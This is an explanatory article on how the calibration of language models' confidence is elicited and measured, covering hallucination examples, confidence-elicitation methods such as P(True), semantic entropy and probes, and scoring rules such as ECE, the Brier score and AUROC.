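# Calibration and error correction in language models used as sources of information

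## What calibration and error correction are, and why an authority needs both

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on language models, and people use them to look up facts as they would in an encyclopedia. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had 1.2 billion weekly users by late September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

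A reader who asks a chatbot a factual question usually gets a fluent answer, but often cannot tell whether it rests on knowledge or a guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from November 2025, when three chatbots were asked what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund and added that it trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. None of the chatbots searched the web first, and none said it did not know.

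Like correct answers, the wrong ones were grammatical and specific, and Claude's included a supporting detail. Comparing the three answers would have raised suspicion, but someone who asks only one chatbot sees no disagreement.

### Where fluent wrong answers come from

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the sentences in this text aren't labeled true or false, and that the model receives only examples of fluent language and learns what it looks like. In post-training, developers train the model further to make it a useful assistant, and they often also try to reduce its false statements.

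Prediction works well for anything that follows a pattern. Spelling and grammar recur in every document, so a large model rarely gets them wrong. A private person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears nowhere in the training text, or only in a single obituary, the model has little or nothing to go on. It can still complete a sentence that begins "She was born on" with a date. The result is a hallucination, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. The style of the sentence reveals little about whether the date is correct, because the model has learned how to write about birthdays whether or not it has learned this person's.

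Telling a model not to guess does not reliably stop it from guessing. In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. This is one anecdote about one model, but it shows two separate failures. The model lacked the fact, as every source lacks some facts, and it answered anyway, which is the failure that calibration concerns.

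### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Confidence is the probability a model assigns, in whatever form, to its answer being right. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Calibration is agreement between the two, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

Calibration is an older idea than language models. The statistician A. P. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) defines it using the standard example of a weather forecaster, who each day states the probability of rain for the next day. He is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days to which he gave a 70% chance of rain, on 30% of the days to which he gave 30%, and so on for every figure he uses.

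A single day can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. A 30% forecast isn't wrong just because it rains, since it should rain on three such days in ten. The test only compares the stated figures with what happened, so nobody has to know the "true" chance of rain on a particular Tuesday, a notion that Dawid regarded with some suspicion. This makes the test easy to apply to questions of fact, where the answer doesn't depend on chance. What PGGB stands for is fixed, for example, so 70% confidence in one expansion of it describes how well informed the answerer is.

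DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, write that listeners can accept a well-calibrated forecaster's predictions at face value. Accuracy does not guarantee this. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had eleven models from 2024 and 2025 answer test questions and state how likely each answer was to be right. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, OpenAI's o3 model got 98% right, but its average stated confidence was 83%. A reader who took that confidence at face value would expect 17 errors in every hundred answers instead of two, and would do a lot of needless checking. Overconfidence is more common, and it is the dangerous kind of mismatch. Across all the question sets, the eleven models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy.

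Calibration does not guarantee usefulness either. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance of rain every day. His forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, but they wouldn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "well-calibrated but clearly useless". ChatGPT's standing notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information has the same weakness. The notice is true, but it is the same under every answer, so it doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

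The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, meaning that his figures do not separate the wet days from the dry ones. For a language model, discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. DeGroot and Fienberg studied a closely related quality, which they called refinement. Roughly, the more refined of two calibrated forecasters is the one whose predictions are closer to 0% or 100%. The most refined forecaster only ever says 0% or 100% and is always right, while the least refined always gives the average.

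A model can be strong in one of the two properties and weak in the other. Suppose three models each answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right. A reader has time to look up 20 of the answers and picks those with the lowest confidence.

| Model | Confidence | Answers that are right | Calibrated? | Errors the reader catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 answers | 80 of 100 | Yes | About 4 of 20 |
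| B | 95% on 80 answers, 20% on the other 20 | 76 of 80, and 4 of 20 | Yes | 16 of 20 |
| C | 99% on 80 answers, 90% on the other 20 | 76 of 80, and 4 of 20 | No | 16 of 20 |

With model A, the reader can only pick 20 answers to check at random. Model B's figures show which answers are weak and how likely they are to be right. Model C's figures sort the answers just as well, but a reader who believed them would see no reason to check anything, since even the worst answers carry 90%. Someone who had kept a record of model C's past answers could correct for this by reading 90% as 20%. Dawid mentions this remedy for human forecasters. If it rains on only 20% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, the listener might do best to read that 30% as 20%. The remedy can't work for model A, because its figures carry no information about which answers are wrong.

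A model can also act on low confidence by abstaining, or declining to answer. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Accuracy alone would rank the older model slightly ahead, although it gave wrong answers almost three times as often. The newer model was still unreliable, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

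A model does not need wide knowledge to abstain well. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough to answer, which is harder. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless as a source of information.

### Warning before an error and repair after it

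An authority is a source whose statements people accept without checking each one. Doctors, auditors and reference books are authorities for most people, who couldn't follow all the reasoning behind a diagnosis or an audit. Because this definition depends only on what the audience does, a source can be an authority without deserving to be one. Philosophers dispute what else an authority needs, including whether it must have beliefs, but this definition is enough to show what its users risk.

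Checking everything an authority says would defeat the purpose of having one. According to Michael and colleagues, users who cannot tell when an answer needs a second source must either monitor the model constantly or stop using it in their work. Users who instead accept what they read need protection both before and after they rely on a bad answer.

Calibration gives the first protection, provided it comes with some discrimination. A reader who knows that an answer has a 70% chance of being right can decide whether that is enough for their purpose. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. A 70% chance may be enough for the acronym, but even 99% may be too low for the elevator, and the reader should check the manufacturer's plate.

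Error correction provides the second. It is the practice of finding, marking and repairing mistakes in a body of knowledge, and telling the people who relied on them. Suppose a handbook prints an elevator capacity limit that is too high. Once somebody notices the error, the publisher has to flag the figure so that new readers do not trust it, replace it in the next edition, and alert the building managers who have already posted it. That last step is easy to neglect, but it is the only one that helps the people the handbook has already misled.

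Even a well-calibrated source needs error correction. When a perfectly calibrated source gives answers with 99% confidence, one in a hundred is wrong, and its confidence level does not identify which ones. If each of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users asked one factual question a week, and a perfectly calibrated model answered every question with 99% confidence, 12 million people a week would get a wrong answer. None of them would have misjudged the odds, and only later correction could help them.

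Calibration is also an average, so a good overall result can hide poor calibration on one subject. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of history and tax questions, always at 80% confidence, and gets 90% of the history and 70% of the tax right. It is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, but a person who asks only about tax gets wrong answers 30% of the time instead of the expected 20%. Dawid points out that when forecasters adjust their figures until the overall record looks right, the figures may still not match outcomes on some other selection of days. To find the problem in this example, someone has to collect the model's errors and notice that they are concentrated in tax.

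Correction cannot replace a warning, because it comes too late for some harms. A reader who has repeated a wrong acronym can take it back the next day, but cannot undo the harm done by overloading an elevator. Somebody also has to suspect a mistake before it can be corrected, and a fluent, specific answer gives little reason to. When a source produces far more statements than anyone can check, its low-confidence answers are the natural place to start, as the reader with time for 20 look-ups found with model B.

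Calibration depends on correction in turn, because nobody can measure it without knowing which answers were wrong. A source's own confidence can't replace that knowledge. Dawid proved that a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability, and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast, must be certain that he will prove well calibrated in the long run, however bad his record becomes. Dawid took this as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster would trust himself so far. Language models are not ideal reasoners of that kind, but somebody outside the model still has to compare its confidence with the facts. The comparison is easy for a weather forecaster, because the next day it either rains or stays dry, but a chatbot's wrong answer about an acronym goes uncounted until a person looks it up.

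## How to find out how confident a model is

A chatbot usually gives an answer without a probability, so anyone who wants to test its calibration first has to obtain a confidence figure for each answer. Researchers have several methods for this, and these can give very different figures for the same answer.

| Method | What it needs | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The probabilities behind the words of the answer | None |
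| P(True) | The probabilities behind one word of a follow-up reply | One short reply |
| Contrastive likelihoods | The probabilities the model gives to a text that somebody else supplies | About ten readings of the claim |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few more words |
| Agreement among repeated answers | Text only | Several more answers, often ten, and a comparison of their meanings |
| Probes | The model's internal activations, and many past answers marked right or wrong | Almost none once the probe exists |

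### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Getting the token probabilities takes no extra computation, but users can see them only if the developer reveals them.

Reading a model's confidence from its token probabilities works best when the answer is a single token. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and read off the probability of each letter. The largest model was well calibrated across a wide range of subjects. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the model chose that option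 too rarely.

Confidence is harder to measure for written-out answers, because there are many ways to say the same thing. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability between them, so each can look unlikely even if the model would almost always name Paris. As Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, token probabilities measure uncertainty about the wording, not the claim. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities. Ten tokens with a probability of 90% each have a combined probability of about 35%.

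Post-training also makes these figures less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models, whose internal numbers are public, before and after post-training on MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. The post-trained models in their normal chat format got about 5 percentage points more answers right, but their expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.06 to 0.22. Post-training itself caused most of that rise, and the chat format added a little.

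### Asking whether a claim is true

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the wording problem by having the model choose between two options. The model first answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. The researchers then show it the question and the answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability of (A), which they call P(True). This measure of confidence depends on a single token, however long the answer is.

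Some of the probability may go to other first tokens, such as "Well". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 60% and "False" has 20%, the confidence is 75%. When neither word is among the most likely tokens, the method gives no figure.

In 2022 experiments, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when researchers asked the question without any examples. Calibration improved when they put 20 solved examples before the question, and improved further when they also showed the model several of its own attempts at the same question. They noticed that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, which makes those answers harder for them to evaluate than someone else's.

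Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, reverse the procedure. P(True) presents a claim and measures how likely the word "true" is. Their method presents the word "true" and measures how likely the claim is. The model reads "The following statement is factually true:" and then the claim. It also reads the same claim after "The following statement is factually false:". The difference is the contrastive factual evidence, E:

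E = log P(claim | "true" sentence) − log P(claim | "false" sentence)

Both terms are per-token averages, so that long claims do not get extreme scores. The paper also averages E over five differently worded pairs of sentences. Rare names and odd phrasing make a claim unlikely after either sentence, so subtracting one term from the other removes much of their effect. Bayes' rule then turns the evidence into a confidence. If true and false claims are equally common, and a claim is 1.5 times as likely after the "true" sentence, the odds that it is true are 1.5 to 1, a confidence of 60%.

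Srey and colleagues tested the method on 48,680 short statements in eight languages, with models of up to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its average ECE of 0.115 was the lowest of the ten methods they compared. Its discrimination varied by language. In English, it gave a true statement a higher figure than a false one 78% of the time, compared with only 58% in Hindi and 60% in Thai. Assigning figures at random would give 50%.

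The calibration error was smallest in the same two languages, Hindi and Thai, at about 0.06. It was small because the method's figures stayed close to 50% and half of the statements were true, even though the method barely distinguished true statements from false ones. The other methods also discriminated poorly in Hindi and Thai, which suggests that the weakness lies in the models. Srey and colleagues partly repaired it by training a small model to give Hindi claims the same evidence as their English translations. Its discrimination in Hindi rose from 57% to 70.5%, compared with 88% in English.

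The method also requires knowing what share of claims are false. If nine in ten are false, the 60% in the example above should be 14%. When Srey and colleagues varied the share but kept assuming it was half, the ECE rose to about 0.4 in the worst case. Someone checking everyday chatbot answers rarely knows the share in advance.

### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In 2022 this took special training. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each paired with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to its accuracy on that type of problem. They then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.22, against 0.37 for its token probabilities (lower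 is better). On multiplication and division, the token probabilities did better, scoring 0.10 against 0.16 for stated confidence.

A year later, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that chat models could state useful probabilities without such training. Many developers hid token probabilities at the time, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers. On science exam questions, the ECE of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo was 0.26 with sampling and 0.23 when the model stated one answer and a probability. Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, cut the ECE to 0.07. Psychologists similarly reduce people's overconfidence by having them consider alternatives. Discrimination hardly changed, which suggests that the extra guesses mainly lowered inflated probabilities.

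The weakness of stated confidence is that it depends on how somebody asks. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways:

- a number from 0 to 100
- one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea"
- a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a pass scores 0

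If all three methods measured the same thing, they would rank the answers similarly. The minimum rank correlation, set in advance, was 0.60, but the three correlations were 0.25, 0.13 and −0.07. The stated confidence levels were also nearly useless for sorting answers, since 13,121 of 15,000 were 90 or higher. Under the scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever confidence is above two-thirds, so a model that states 90% should never pass, but the models passed on 27% of those questions.

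These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and other tests have given better results. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which two models from different families answered 100 trivia questions. The models stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one about 95% of the time, although one model made only nine errors and the other eight. Rewording the request without changing its meaning shifted the stated confidence by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. This moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a cut-off of 80%, so a cut-off chosen with one wording may not suit another.

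### The bias toward a model's own answers

P(True) and stated confidence both ask a model to judge an answer it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence is affected by the answer being its own. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of messages, each labelled as the user's or the assistant's. The researchers inserted each of the four options of an MMLU question in turn, once as the assistant's reply and once inside the user's message. They then asked for the model's confidence in three forms: P(True), a percentage, and a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high".

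The six models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. All of them gave the same answer more confidence when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for the word scale. It varied widely, and on the word scale it ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama to 46 for the larger Qwen3. The researchers supplied all four options, so most of the "own" answers were ones the model would not have chosen, and the label alone was enough to raise its confidence. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, would have had the opposite effect.

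The remedy is to present the model's answer as user input and then ask the model how likely the answer is to be right. This requires no retraining and, averaged over the six models, lowered the ECE by 10 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 26 for the word scale. The paper reports the last figure as "up to 26%". The pattern also held for mathematical word problems, questions about common misconceptions and questions without listed options. In GPT-5.2, a commercial OpenAI model, the difference in ECE was 8 to 11 points.

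Presenting the answer options as the user's rather than the model's own reduces overconfidence but does not remove it. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the form of the question, the average total was 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

### Agreement among repeated answers

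Chatbots pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. If a model has learned a fact well, the answers usually agree. If it is guessing, they often vary, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this variation that ignores differences in wording.

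They sample several answers to a question and sort them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. The semantic entropy is then

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. Seven answers name Canberra, in various wordings, two name Sydney and one names Melbourne.

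| Meaning | Answers | Share (p) | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

The entropy is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers named Canberra, because the only share would be 1 and ln 1 is 0. Ten different cities would give 2.30, the maximum for ten answers. A measure that compared exact wordings would also give 2.30 for the original ten answers if no two were worded identically, even though seven of them agree. Entropy is a score, not a probability, but one can get a probability by taking the share of the largest group, here 70%, or by checking how often past answers with a similar entropy were right.

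Farquhar and colleagues tested a version that weights answers by their token probabilities. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 70% for P(True) and 69% for entropy over exact wordings. The simple count used in the example performed about as well, and it needs only the text of the answers.

Sorting answers by meaning can go wrong. One model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as 1998 and sometimes as 1 October 1998, so the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer as doubtful. More seriously, comparing answers cannot detect an error that a model repeats. Ten answers that all wrongly named Sydney would have an entropy of 0. In Meyer and colleagues' small test, which compared each answer with three more, all three agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine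 errors and two of the other's eight.

Asking a model the same question several times may still be worth the extra computation. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals of confidence on the same 842 questions. Stated confidence, after rescaling, had a smaller calibration error than agreement among ten answers, but only because it stayed close to the average accuracy. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well and had the best Brier score, at 0.147, compared with 0.171 for stated confidence.

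### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict whether the model's answer is right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried an early, related method, in which they trained a model with an additional output to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. Given one trivia question it could answer and one it couldn't, the model rated its chance of success higher on the first 86% of the time. On a test of completing passages, which it hadn't been trained on, this fell to 61%.

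Later probes leave the model unchanged. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) read the activations after the question and before the first word of the answer, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they predicted correct answers better than the models' stated confidence did. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained in one domain, such as factual questions, do not consistently work in another, such as mathematics. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Correctness Is a Direction*. In two small models, the pattern of activations that marked a right answer on science questions was almost unrelated to the pattern for questions about common misconceptions.

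A probe may also succeed without detecting anything like knowledge, because the question itself can show how hard it is. Questions about obscure people, for example, are harder than questions about famous ones. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether repeated answers would disagree. On factual questions, in 9 of 11 cases, a classifier that only counted the words in the question did at least as well as a probe at the first layer where the probe became useful. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over features of the question. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the answer's text also matched or beat probes when models wrote their own answers.

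*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* argues that a model's activations must contain its decision whether to refuse a question, but need not represent whether its answer is correct, because that depends on the world. Activations still seem to contain some information about correctness beyond what the output provides. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to a detector that already used the model's output made it rank right answers above wrong ones more often in all four tests, by 0.2 to 6 percentage points.

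### Choosing a method

Users of a closed commercial model can always examine its text output, and some developers also reveal token probabilities, as OpenAI eventually did for GPT-4. Asking the model for its confidence in an answer as a percentage takes little computation. The answer should be presented as user input, and the request should be worded the same way every time. If an error would have serious consequences, the user can sample ten answers, count how many share each meaning, and compute the semantic entropy from those counts. Neither method is safe to rely on alone for hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, but it was only 0.31, and the sample was too small to rank the three reliably.

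Anyone with an open model can use every method. A probe is a good choice when the model answers many questions of one kind and somebody has already graded a few hundred answers. In Ghosh and colleagues' comparison, probes had a Brier score of 0.152, close to the 0.147 for agreement, and did not need the nine additional answers that agreement did. Before relying on a probe, its builders should check that it beats a classifier given only the question. Contrastive likelihoods are suited to checking finished claims in English when the share of false ones is roughly known.

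A long answer needs a confidence figure for each claim, since a biography can have the right birthplace and the wrong employer. Stated confidence is a weak guide to which claims are true. When Meyer and colleagues examined 100 biographical claims with confidence tags, the true ones had only modestly higher figures than the false ones. Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to long answers. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. This method found false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was true, but longer texts require more sampling. A biography with seven claims and two questions per claim takes 42 additional answers.

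## How to score a model's confidence

Once every answer has a confidence figure and a grade of right or wrong, researchers can compare the two. They use several scores because each one leaves out something a reader needs to know.

An invented example shows how the scores differ. A model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right. Its accuracy is 69%.

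### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. In the example, answers at 90% confidence are right 75% of the time and answers at 60% are right 60% of the time, which gives two points. Perfect calibration would put both on the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence. The 90% point lies well below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident in its surest answers. When a model uses many different confidence levels, researchers group the answers into bins, such as 80% to 90%, and plot one point per bin. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and an eleventh for answers at exactly 100%, which separated claims of certainty from other answers.

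The simplest summary is signed overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In the example it is 78% − 69%, or 9 percentage points. A negative figure means underconfidence.

Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this figure. Suppose 33 of the 40 answers at 60% had been right instead of 24. The model would be too sure of one group and not sure enough of the other, but its average confidence and its accuracy would both be 78%. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by taking the size of the gap in each bin, whatever its direction, and weighting it by the bin's share of the answers:

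ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. The original example gives 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09. The altered one gives 0.18, although its signed overconfidence is zero.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the example model gave 69% confidence for every answer, its ECE would be 0, but its confidence would be as useless as a forecast that always gives a 30% chance of rain. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of the same problem with very accurate models. A model that is right 97% of the time and always states 99% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02.

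### The Brier score

The Brier score looks at each answer separately, so it needs no bins. With c for the confidence in an answer, and y equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the score is the average squared difference:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (c − y)²

In the example, each right answer at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and each wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The sum is 22.2, so the Brier score is 0.222, and lower scores are better.

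The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that honest reporting gives the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster believes that an answer has probability p of being right but reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who is 75% sure and reports 75% has an expected score of 0.1875. Reporting 90% instead raises the expected score by 0.15², or 0.0225.

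The score would lose this property without the square. If the penalty were just the distance between confidence and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.375 for reporting 75% and 0.25 for reporting 100%, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) lists another proper rule, the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A wrong answer at 100% confidence therefore gets an infinite penalty. This makes the score awkward for language models, which sometimes state 100% confidence in most of their answers and get many of those wrong.

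A Brier score means little without a reference point, such as the 0.25 a model always gets by stating 50% for everything. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses four-option questions, on which random guessing at 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875. It also scores a refusal as such a guess. Leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better.

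The guesser's 0.1875 is better than the example model's 0.222, although the guesser is right far less often. A model that is mostly wrong can still earn a good Brier score if it reports low confidence. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) finds that this makes the score misleading in languages that a model barely understands, and advises against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is no better than chance.

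### What the Brier score contains

If the example model always gave 69% as its confidence, its Brier score would be 0.2139, slightly better than its actual score of 0.222. If its two confidence levels were corrected to match its accuracy at each level, 75% and 60%, its score would be 0.2085. These three scores are enough to split the actual score into parts.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the split in 1973:

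Brier score = calibration − resolution + uncertainty

If c_k is a confidence level, a_k the accuracy of the answers at that level, and a the overall accuracy, the parts are

calibration = Σ (n_k / n)(c_k − a_k)²
resolution = Σ (n_k / n)(a_k − a)²
uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that each part is also a simple comparison between forecasts.

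| Part | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Original score minus corrected score: 0.2220 − 0.2085 | 0.0135 |
| Resolution | Constant score minus corrected score: 0.2139 − 0.2085 | 0.0054 |
| Uncertainty | Constant score | 0.2139 |

The calibration part measures how far the stated confidence is from the actual accuracy. All of it comes from the 60 answers at 90%, each of which has an expected penalty 0.0225 higher than it would be if the stated confidence matched the accuracy. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by knowing only the overall accuracy. It is largest when half the answers are right, and zero when all or none are.

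A constant 69% scores better than the original figures because the model gains 0.0054 by separating stronger answers from weaker ones but loses 0.0135 by overstating its confidence in the stronger ones. Correcting the figures removes that loss without reducing the gain.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that resolution does not measure whether higher confidence goes with right or wrong answers. A model that gave 0% to every right answer and 100% to every wrong one would have the highest possible resolution and the worst possible calibration. Resolution also becomes meaningless when nearly every answer has its own confidence figure. Correcting each figure to the accuracy of a single answer turns it into 0% or 100%, so any model gets a perfect corrected score. To avoid this, researchers have to group the answers or fit a smooth correction curve.

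### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination directly. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

The example has 69 right and 31 wrong answers, which make 2,139 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 720 pairs, and the two are tied in 1,059. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or 0.58. It would be 1 if every right answer had higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if all the answers had the same confidence. The 79% that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy was an AUROC.

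Only the order of the figures matters, so correcting 90% to 75% leaves the AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, it cannot reveal overconfidence.

Neither AUROC nor the Brier score gives the error rate a reader would face if the model abstained on its weakest answers. A risk–coverage curve does. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

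coverage = answers given / questions asked
selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Researchers draw the curve by adding answers in order of confidence, from highest to lowest. At full coverage, the example model has a risk of 31%. If it gives only the answers at 90% confidence, coverage falls to 60% and risk to 25%. No confidence cut-off makes this model accurate enough for a user who can accept at most one error in ten.

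The area under the curve summarizes the results at all the cut-offs. It is about 0.26 for the example, compared with 0.31 for a model that gives every answer 69% confidence. Even perfect sorting would leave an area of 0.05, because the 31 wrong answers must be included by the time coverage reaches 100%. Researchers often subtract this minimum and report the excess, here 0.21. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a test of models in African languages, reports this excess area alongside accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

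| Confidence figures | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors in the 60 surest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 90% and 60% | 0.09 | 0.2220 | 0.58 | 25% |
| Constant: 69% | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.50 | 31% (any 60) |
| Corrected: 75% and 60% | 0 | 0.2085 | 0.58 | 25% |

### Bins and small samples

The example has only two confidence levels, so grouping the answers is easy. With more levels, the choice of bins can change the result. A single bin from 50% to 100% would hide the whole error in the altered example, giving an ECE of 0 instead of 0.18.

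Dimitriadis and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, over the summer of 2016. The diagrams looked drastically different depending on whether they used nine, ten or eleven equal bins. They propose letting an algorithm choose the bins, assuming that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. The algorithm sorts the forecasts by confidence and starts with a separate bin for each value. Whenever a bin has lower accuracy than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two, repeating this until no such drop remains.

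Two papers use simpler remedies. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts the same number of answers in every bin, so that no bin is nearly empty. Some researchers call a version of this adaptive calibration error. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the largest number of bins for which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

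When models state their confidence, they mostly use a few round numbers, which leaves most equal-width bins almost empty. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that each of six models used its three most common values for 78% to 92% of its answers. Since the models used only 15 to 28 different values, it may be simpler to treat each common value as its own group. The number of bins does not always matter, however. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, one model's ECE in languages other than English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% with 10 to 25 bins.

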